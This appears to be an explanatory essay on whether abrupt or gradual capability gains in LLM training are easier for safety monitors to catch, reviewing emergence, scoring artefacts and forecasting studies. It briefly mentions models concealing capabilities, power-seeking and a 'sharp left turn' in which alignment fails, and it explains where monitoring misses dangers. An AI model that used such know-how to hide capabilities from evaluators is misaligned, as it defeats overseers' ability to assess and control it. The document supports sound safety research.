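# Sudden or gradual: which kind of capability gain during training is easier for safety monitors to catch?

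## What is the disagreement about sudden and gradual learning?

A large language model gains its abilities during training, the process that turns a network of random numbers into a program that can write, translate or code. Some abilities improve gradually. Others seem to appear within a short stretch of training, after a long period in which tests found nothing. Safety monitors test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, while its developer is still training it. They want warning of such an ability before it appears. Researchers disagree about which pattern makes that easier, partly because they use the same words for different things.

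### How a model learns and how testers score it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model reads huge amounts of text and predicts each next piece. The loss measures how badly it predicts. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change to each weight would change the loss, and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Each such update is a training step. Programmers specify how the model learns from data, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They don't enter grammar rules or facts themselves, and they find out afterwards what the model can do.

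Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually follow. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check grades the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can produce sudden gains for a separate reason. The model gets no reward to learn from until it first succeeds at a task, but after a few successes it succeeds more often and so gets more reward.

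During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Testers can run and examine it like a finished model while training continues.

To test a checkpoint, monitors give it a set of tasks, use a marking rule to score each output, and average the scores. The tasks, the rule and the prompt can each affect the result. For example, CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without further training. A capability is therefore best defined as a task the model can do when it is prompted properly or given the right tools, and a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

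Researchers often call the arrival of a new capability "emergence". In the study of complex systems, the word has an older, broader meaning: a whole that is hard to predict from its parts, which describes everything a neural network learns. In the narrower sense, emergence is abrupt when a capability score goes from near chance to high within a small part of training or of the range of scales, and smooth when the score rises gradually enough for earlier values to indicate later ones. Loss generally falls smoothly as developers build larger models. Scores on individual tasks change less evenly, though some researchers hold that much of this unevenness is an artefact of how the tasks are scored.

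### Steps, scale and dates

People who write about sudden gains measure a skill's growth against three different quantities. Someone who follows a single run plots the skill at each checkpoint against training steps. Someone who compares finished models plots each model's skill against its size or the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train it. The public sees neither of these quantities and tracks gains by date.

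A skill can jump on one of these axes without jumping on another. Suppose every model in a family learns to copy repeated text abruptly, but early in its training. Each training run shows a jump, but a comparison of the finished models doesn't, because even the smallest has the skill by the end. Or suppose a developer trains each new model with ten times the compute of the last, and a skill grows steadily over that tenfold range. The old model fails and the new one succeeds, and the gradual growth is hidden because nobody trained the models in between. Release dates can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a company watches a score climb for three months before releasing the model, people outside the company see the whole gain at once.

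A monitor that runs during training has to raise its alarm at some training step, but the people who respond work in days and weeks. Writers often cite evidence that learning is sudden or gradual on one axis, such as training steps, as if it settled the question for others, such as calendar time.

### What a monitor could prefer

The question of which pattern to prefer has a similar problem. It may be about how a monitor with a limited budget for tests should direct its attention. In that case, the developer decides how to train the model, and the monitor chooses between watching for abrupt changes and fitting curves to gradual ones.

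The disagreement may instead be about measurement. Suppose a test asks a model to complete ten stages of a simulated break-in. One marking rule gives a point only for reaching the end, and another gives a tenth of a point per stage. The second will usually produce a smoother curve for the same model. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that such substitute scores should be taken seriously only if they predict the result people care about. At the time of writing, he had seen no substantial evidence that they could predict performance on exact-answer or multiple-choice tests. Wei had an interest in the matter, as lead author of the 2022 paper that popularized the phrase "emergent abilities", but the condition is fair. It is also hard to meet for the worst dangers. CSET doubts that anyone could easily devise a partial-credit score that would forecast when a model will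 give significant help to someone planning a biological attack.

Lastly, the question may be an engineering one about whether developers should change the data or the training method so that models really do learn skills gradually. Unlike changing a marking rule, which leaves the model as it was, this would produce a different model, perhaps a slower or weaker one.

A person can give different answers to these questions without contradiction. For example, someone can reasonably think that monitors should concentrate on jumps and also wish there were fewer of them.

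### Transitions as landmarks

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structure forms inside a network during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) sets out its working hypothesis that enough of this structure forms in phase transitions, short periods of qualitative change, for those transitions to divide training into meaningful stages. Detecting a transition would then show evaluators "when and where to look", so they would not have to treat all checkpoints alike. In the best case, the developer could prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or abandon the run. Several of the same people founded the research organisation Timaeus, whose October 2023 announcement summarised the idea as "phase transitions organize learning".

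The expectation of sudden change comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory describes an idealised learner that, after seeing n examples, spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights. Different regions of settings compete for that belief, and each has a cost of roughly

nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per example in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the region's solution is. Belief concentrates where the cost is lowest. With few examples, a simple and inaccurate region can win because its λ is small. But the first term grows faster than the second, so at some value of n a more accurate and more complex region becomes cheaper. Most of the belief then shifts to that region over a short range of n, without settling on anything in between.

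Unlike the ideal learner, an actual training run follows a single path through the possible weights in small steps. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and conjecture that transitions in the ideal learner and in training are related because both depend on the geometry of the loss. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed their post, counted the missing link between the ideal learner and the real training algorithm among the theory's main gaps. Kosoy also doubted that transitions should be central to the theory, since it might explain how networks generalise whether or not learning is abrupt.

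John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. Wentworth argued that change between transitions is slow enough for observers to extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions are what a safety effort most needs to detect. I think this is the best reason to watch for jumps, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer them.

 

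The programme's founders described several ways it could fail. Transitions may be too rare, with most structure building up gradually and leaving no marker, or so common that nobody can sort the important ones from the rest. A single transition may involve most of the network, so that finding it doesn't narrow the search. The structures may also form in isolation, so that understanding each one doesn't explain the whole model. A monitor that looks for transitions would miss dangers if transitions were too rare and raise constant alarms if they were too common. Timaeus acknowledged in its announcement that nobody yet knew how common they are. A member of the group, answering questions there, expected large transitions to be the easiest to find, but could imagine the approach failing if everything relevant to safety happened in small ones.

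Another worry is that monitors may detect a transition too late. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the agenda, noted that test performance lags behind a transition. Measures from the theory seemed to change sooner, but he did not know whether they would change soon enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

### Extrapolating gradual gains

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. If that is right, a developer can use present trends to estimate when a model will cross a dangerous threshold and build defences beforehand, without having to prepare for every imaginable ability at once.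 For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking.

Shah and colleagues base their argument partly on how heavily funded technologies advance. Thousands of researchers split the work into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one seldom speeds up overall progress much, because the unsolved ones become bottlenecks. They would still accept a sudden gain if it doesn't take the model from incapable to reliable in one step, if such surprises are rare, and if the gain stays within a narrow skill. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and at some point it would be too wide for any developer to maintain.

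The word "general" matters here because an average over many tasks can rise smoothly while performance on one of them jumps. Shah and colleagues reply that a model with a single new skill will usually lack the others it needs to do serious harm. That is plausible for a long, complicated scheme that the model has to carry out alone, but less reassuring for something like finding critical software vulnerabilities, where a human attacker could supply whatever the model lacks.

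Their assumption also concerns progress relative to research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort could grow explosively, and progress could stay on trend relative to effort while looking like a jump on the calendar. Shah and colleagues expect that AI would by then have to do much of the safety work as well. A commentator, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, found the reliance on continuity "scary as all hell". The assumption is also about successive generations of models, so it could hold even if every individual training run were full of abrupt changes, which means that Shah and colleagues and the Timaeus group could both be right.

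An earlier argument about extrapolation took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. Nate Soares had used the phrase "sharp left turn" to mean a point when an AI system's capabilities suddenly generalise very widely and its alignment, roughly its tendency to do what people intend, fails to keep up. In 2022 another writer on the forum suggested that people may be able to predict such turns. The probability that a model assigns to a correct answer sometimes rises while the visible score is still flat, so perhaps monitors could track the probability of deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in the same way. The writer later narrowed the claim, saying that the trend might show whether a behaviour will appear but would not show when.

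An arithmetic problem has a correct answer whose probability one can track, but commenters asked what the equivalent would be for a model's ability to conceal what it can do. They also objected that the post showed smooth curves for skills that later arrived. If skills that never arrive have equally smooth curves, the method would produce false alarms.

One commenter replied that when a capability surprises people, they will probably find in retrospect that they didn't know what to measure. Real changes inside the network, the dynamics of reinforcement learning and scores that hide progress could all produce an apparent jump, and in each case the sensible response is to get better at finding measures that change before it. This argument has a lot of merit, but it is hard to refute because somebody can nearly always find a quantity that had been rising once the jump has happened. A monitor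 has to identify that quantity in advance.

### Why jumps weaken earlier tests

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how networks work internally and its uses for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see jumps mainly as a problem for testing. If a little more training or scale can add a capability, they argue, then tests of intermediate checkpoints offer "limited assurance about the final model". Trends from smaller models have the same weakness. A test covers only the version examined, and the developer keeps changing the weights afterward. A clean result stays roughly valid for a while if learning is smooth, but nobody knows how long it will hold if jumps are possible.

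Barez and colleagues leave open the possibility that monitoring can work. Behaviour and internal structure can change at different times, and one can change more sharply than the other. A score can jump even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually, as in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Someone monitoring the network's internals might therefore get a warning that no behavioural test could give. But nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what they should have measured, and then look for it in saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues want predictions made before the outcome.

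The two sides disagree less directly than their slogans suggest, since hardly anyone in the debate thinks a dangerous skill is safer if it arrives suddenly. They disagree about how often dangerous skills arrive suddenly during training, whether something measurable changes beforehand, and whether a monitor could recognise that change without already knowing which skill will emerge.

### What counts as a useful warning

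Lead time is the amount of training between a warning and the event it warns of. Response time is how long people need to act on the warning by running fuller tests, tightening security around the weights, adding safeguards or deciding to stop. A warning helps only if the lead time, converted into days, is longer than the response time. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and a correct warning comes 2% of the run before a dangerous capability appears. The developer has two days to respond, which is too little if it needs three weeks to prepare. Shah and colleagues accept that a developer can sometimes mount an emergency effort after a surprise, but they consider this too expensive as a general strategy.

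The developer can also gain time by pausing the run, but then false alarms matter. A false alarm is a warning in a run where the capability never arrives. If a monitor calls for a two-day pause at each of 20 harmless transitions, a 100-day run loses 40 days, and the developer will probably start ignoring the warnings well before the end. Missed capabilities matter too, since a monitor could avoid every false alarm by never raising one.

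A gradual rise can offer a long lead time, but no point on the curve stands out as the moment to act, so somebody has to choose a threshold. A low threshold will flag many curves that later level off, while a high one leaves little of that lead time. An abrupt rise is easy to recognise, but only once the capability has arrived, so there is no lead time unless the monitor was also tracking a measure that changed earlier.

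## How much of the suddenness comes from the way a skill is scored?

The dispute over scoring began with comparisons of finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

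"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without a major change of design, which showed that a larger model was enough.

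Wei and colleagues did not think that an ability requires a fixed model size, since better training data could produce it in smaller models. Their graphs also had wide gaps between model sizes. PaLM came in only three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so the graphs could not show how its scores changed between them.

### How steady gains can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that a scoring rule that accepts only perfect answers can hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo modeled this effect mathematically and tested the model in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

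A language model writes answers in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p to the power 10.

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Probability that all ten are right |
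|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

On ten-token answers, a model that improves its per-token accuracy, p, from 0.50 to 0.80 has learned a lot, but its score for perfect answers only reaches 0.11. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 then takes that score to 0.90. The rise comes even later with longer answers. To get half its answers perfect, a model needs p of about 0.93 when answers have ten tokens and about 0.99 when they have fifty.

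Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale by assuming that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N weights and an answer of k tokens, they write

loss = (N/c)^α, p = exp(−loss), score ≈ p^k

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Nothing in these formulas jumps. But if someone plots the score against size, with each step along the axis standing for a tenfold increase, the curve looks flat and then steep.

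Multiple-choice tests can distort measured progress in a different way. The model earns a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the mark from zero to full. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the general case as a continuous underlying score that earns credit only above a threshold. If the underlying scores for most questions are just below the threshold, a small improvement will raise many of them above it at once.

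Small tests make this worse. At p = 0.60, about six answers in a thousand are perfect, so a 100-question test will more often than not record zero, and the model will seem to have no ability.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote is false. Mistakes often occur together, as when a model fails to carry in an addition and gets several digits wrong. If 95% of tokens are right in a set of ten-token answers, the share of perfect answers could be anywhere from 50%, if no answer contains more than one mistake, to 95%, if all the mistakes fall in the same few answers. Testers therefore have to measure the share of perfect answers directly, because they can't work it out from the token accuracy.

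### Changing the marks without changing the model

The first experiment used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. When they required perfect answers, performance on the longer ones rose sharply with model size. When they counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each answer, performance improved much more smoothly. They then generated extra questions and found that even the smallest models got more answers perfect than expected by chance.

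"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of the collection's 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence in even one pairing of task and model family. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, exact-match and multiple-choice scores accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The paper also rescored LaMDA, whose outputs were public, and the jumps disappeared when it replaced multiple-choice marks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

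Lastly, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt gains. Larger networks got steadily better at compressing and reconstructing photographs. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the steady gain became a sharp one. They got similar results by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters or digits correctly in a row. This is good evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't show which jumps in language models arose this way.

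In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found the case that scoring causes the suddenness weaker than it looked. If the right sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token needs correcting, but the answer is off by 7,000. A score that treats this answer as nearly right may not measure arithmetic. They also noticed that the graph with extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

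Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff in the BIG-Bench count. For a skill to count as emergent, its total gain had to be about 100 times the typical gain between neighbouring models. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. The cutoff seems far too strict, though the objection doesn't affect the hand-labelled list. Separately, the 92% figure means little unless we know how many of the tests used those two scores.

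Schaeffer and colleagues said that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that they had not shown that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in a university news article, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of human-level AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that much confidence, because they rescored tasks with known answers after larger models had already succeeded.

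### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei replied that for many tasks the strict score is the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it is unclear how much credit 37 deserves. This supports strict scoring but doesn't show whether the model itself changed suddenly. Wei also pointed to a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where loss on the correct answer had a large kink as the models grew. Since loss reflects small improvements, strict scoring can't explain the kink. Several partial-credit scores that Wei showed from BIG-Bench also rose sharply at the same model size as the strict ones.

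Those partial-credit scores are weaker evidence, because such scores can also change sharply when the underlying skill changes only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU, a common measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and found that a small change in the error rate per token could change the score a lot.

The most detailed reply tested models at checkpoints during training, which is closer to a monitor's situation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them about every 43 billion tokens, or less than 2% of each run. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then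 began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent; and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

When Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option still had a threshold at the same place. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement didn't reflect knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score falls to 0.75, although it still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only a score below 0.75 shows some knowledge of the questions. In their reconstruction of the LaMDA results, which involves a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues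 scaled the scores, only the largest model scored below 0.75.

Du and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the claim that continuous scores remove every threshold. It is weaker evidence of sudden learning, because scores rose gradually after the model passed the threshold. A monitor can't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve, but may still have time to respond once it begins. A monitor also can't rely on the same threshold, a loss of 2.2, for another developer's model, because the value depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens.

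### Smooth scores can still be hard to predict

Some of the people who had called emergence a mirage later found a limit to their own remedy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. They first measured the log probability of the correct answer among everything a model could write. On one set of science questions, this measure correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, the proportion fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore it, and with ordinary accuracy it was lower still.

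A measure that tracks only the probability of the correct option can rise smoothly while the model gets worse at answering, because it leaves out the wrong options. Suppose the correct option's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong option's rises from 1% to 6%. The measure shows progress, but the model used to get the question right and now gets it wrong. Du and colleagues made much the same objection to an earlier study that had tracked only the correct options.

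### Luck and the single training run

Chance may also account for some jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the seed, the random starting point of a run. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At some sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to do this and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A developer who trains only one model at each size would see a jump if the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next succeeded.

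Zhao and colleagues could not train large models hundreds of times, so they took a language model with half a billion weights, randomised its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each version further on news articles and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most versions scored near zero. With 10% they split into two groups, and with more than 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The loss, a continuous measure of error, also fell into distinct groups at the 10% mix, so the split wasn't just an effect of exact marking. But the versions near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, so part of what looked like missing knowledge may have been a failure to follow the format, which better elicitation might have fixed.

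If this explanation holds for large models, both sides are partly right. Each model either has the skill or lacks it, but the odds of acquiring it change smoothly with scale. Sun and Wang's 2025 analysis of thousands of public models, as described by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The same explanation could account for this result, because pooling many models can blur jumps that occur at different sizes. A monitor watching a single run could still see a sudden jump.

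### Where the debate stands

Researchers still summarise the evidence differently. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) credits Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo with showing that apparent emergence "largely evaporates" under continuous scores. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains only some of the reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and inside networks during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, in which several continuous statistics changed abruptly within the same short stretch of training but the loss curve did not. However, these statistics included word length and vocabulary, and a model's writing style can change suddenly without the model gaining a new skill.

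The conclusion of Barez and colleagues fits the evidence better. Several of the best-known jumps look much less sudden when scored another way, but a few clear exceptions show that scoring doesn't explain all of them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common each kind of jump is among dangerous skills.

Others think score curves are the wrong evidence. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, and uses the word in its older sense from the study of complex systems. Berti and colleagues want researchers to identify an internal mechanism before they call an ability emergent. They may be right about the word, but a skill can be emergent in Havlík's sense whether it arrives quickly or slowly, so settling the definition wouldn't help a monitor much.

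*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a fairly direct test for individual skills. Evaluators give a benchmark both a strict and a continuous score, use smaller models' continuous scores to predict where the strict score will rise, and compare the prediction with the result. A break in the continuous score would be evidence of a real jump. Predicting the rise in advance is much better than choosing a smooth curve afterwards, because the prediction can fail.

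### What a monitor should record

A sudden gain can matter even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each month, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises steeply as their jumps approach that height. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, particularly those that need a long chain of reasoning in which one bad step ruins the rest. The abruptness then comes from the task, and changing how it is scored doesn't make the consequences more gradual.

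In the earlier example of a ten-stage break-in, a model that clears each stage with probability 0.60 completes about 0.6% of its attempts, if the stages are independent. A monitor who counts only completed break-ins will probably see none in a short test. The success rate for each stage would show that the model already has part of the skill, and if that rate rises to 0.80 at a later checkpoint, the monitor can act on the trend before the completion rate looks high.

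The completion rate matters too, because it measures something closer to the actual harm. But it can understate the danger when attackers can retry. A model that completes 11% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The 90% figure is relevant for an attacker who can fail many times, such as someone probing thousands of badly defended computers, but not for one whose first failure alerts the defenders.

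An average over stages can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model always passes the first nine stages of a task and always fails the tenth. Its partial-credit score is 0.90, and the formula for independent stages would predict that it completes 35% of its attempts, but it completes none. It might learn the missing stage next week or not for years. A monitor therefore needs the result for each stage as well as the average. It should also sometimes start the model at a later stage, because a model that always fails at stage two would otherwise never be tested on stage seven.

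Recording both kinds of score takes little extra work if the monitor saves the model's full outputs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could rescore GPT-3's arithmetic because they had its answers as well as the totals. A monitor who saves the answers can also rescore old checkpoints when someone thinks of a better scoring method.

Sometimes no useful partial score exists. Barak notes that people may not know how to break a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, and CSET has the same doubt about measuring a model's help with biological attacks. Evaluators then have to test the whole task many times, and a score of zero doesn't prove that the model can't do it. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% with the same confidence takes about 1,000 failures in a row.

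## How well do smooth trends predict what a larger model can do?

A gradual gain helps a monitor only if somebody can extend the curve correctly. Researchers have tried to do this for years, mostly by using small models to forecast how larger ones will perform. They can usually forecast a larger model's loss well, but their forecasts of its score on a particular task are much less reliable, especially when the smaller models can't do the task at all.

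### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. First, a developer trains several small models, plots their loss against size or compute, and extends the curve to the model it plans to build. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, write this curve as

loss = cN^(−α) + L₀

where N is the number of weights, c and α are positive constants, and L₀ is the error that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly random.

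*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how to calculate a model's loss. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

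In the second step, the developer plots the small models' task scores against their losses, fits another curve, and reads off the score at the loss expected for the larger model. Many researchers predict scores from loss rather than directly from compute because models with the same loss tend to score about the same, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*).

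The trouble is that a small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. Suppose a task has this relationship between loss and score:

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.15 | 0.1% |
| 2.10 | 0.7% |
| 2.05 | 8% |
| 2.00 | 50% |
| 1.95 | 92% |
| 1.90 | 99% |

A developer who expects a loss of 2.15 and gets 2.10 will hardly notice the difference in the score. If the developer expects 2.05 and gets 2.00, the error in the loss is just as small, less than 3%, but the model succeeds half the time instead of the expected 8%. Forecasts therefore look most accurate while the model is still far from acquiring the skill, and go wrong just as it acquires it.

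The example also assumes the developer knows the second curve. If every small model scores about zero, the developer has no data from the steep part and can't tell where it begins.

### Forecasting from rare successes

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's performance on coding problems from much smaller models. Hu and colleagues say the small models used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, while *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) puts the difference at a factor of 1,000. OpenAI didn't publish its method, and it acknowledged that it couldn't predict some abilities. The forecast also concerned problems that the smaller models could already sometimes solve.

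Hu and colleagues tried something similar in public, starting from success rates so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice or reaches about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

They then derived a curve for these rates in much the same way as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, by multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the loss on every token falls at the same rate as models grow, and a large enough model could get the answer right every time, this gives

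success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 100. Continuing the tenfold improvement would give 10% for the next model and 100% for the one after that, while the formula gives 4.6% and 13%.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights to forecast the success rates of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted one curve to a whole test and also a separate curve to each problem, since a model may have mastered the easy problems while its success on the hard ones is still close to zero. For problems that the small models never solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

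| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Coding, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is the first row, where the better forecast was off by only 0.05% of the true value. On the film task, the same method's forecast was 19% too high and less accurate than the simpler method's, though even that would be good enough for most safety purposes. The short extrapolation is a larger concern. The 2.4-billion-weight model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and it used about 2.6 times the compute because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size.

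In a second, less successful experiment, Hu and colleagues tested the models on eight tasks that require working out an unusual pattern from four examples. The formula didn't fit the results on five of them, because performance improved faster and faster as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the fit.

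Hu and colleagues proved that if success at each step of a task follows their formula, success at the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits overall success. Having many steps therefore would not explain this acceleration. For a task like the ten-stage break-in, a monitor who used the formula would then overestimate the danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

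Hu and colleagues offer a worrying explanation for why performance on some tasks improves faster as models grow. A model may contain two circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular computations) that can both solve the task. One works better in small models, while the other starts out worse but improves faster with size and eventually overtakes it. A monitor who fits a curve to small models would see only the first circuit's effect and underestimate what larger models can do. Hu and colleagues showed that a two-circuit model fits the data well, but they didn't look for the circuits inside the network, and they call their validation superficial. They also fitted the accelerating curves only after they had the results, and didn't forecast any.

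Repeated sampling needs a quick, reliable way to check each answer. Running a short program against a set of tests is easy, but checking 100,000 plans for a laboratory procedure is impractical. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time, which hides any small improvement.

### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a skill early

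Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning a weak model on examples of a task can bring out a skill that would otherwise appear only in a stronger model. With more examples, the skill appears in even weaker models. They worked backwards from this pattern to predict how strong a model must be to have the skill without fine-tuning.

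They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance and A is the slope of the rise. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E, and they model the movement as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants that they fit to the data. To forecast when an ordinary model will acquire the skill, they reduce D to the handful of examples that testers normally put in a prompt.

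Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models, with four benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics problems, commonsense questions, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion-weight model's checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the 7- and 13-billion-weight models learned each task before the end of training. Using only the 3-billion-weight checkpoints, the researchers predicted E to within 0.1 on every benchmark.

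They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it succeeded with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the skill, and on the mathematics problems with 3.9 times less. The figure was only 1.9 for commonsense and 2.3 for grammar. One forecast for the mathematics problems failed after an earlier one had succeeded, probably because of noise, so more data didn't always help.

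An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In their last experiment, Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion weights, almost always failed. They predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with 325 billion weights, with an uncertainty range of 250 to 500 billion. Near that scale, a drop of 0.15 takes a model more than four times as large. Snell and colleagues had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

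In addition, larger models were known to have learned all four benchmarks in the main test. The results are therefore weak evidence about false alarms, since the method was never tested on a skill that larger models failed to learn. Snell and colleagues add that the method might not work for models with a different design, or for agents that have to combine many skills.

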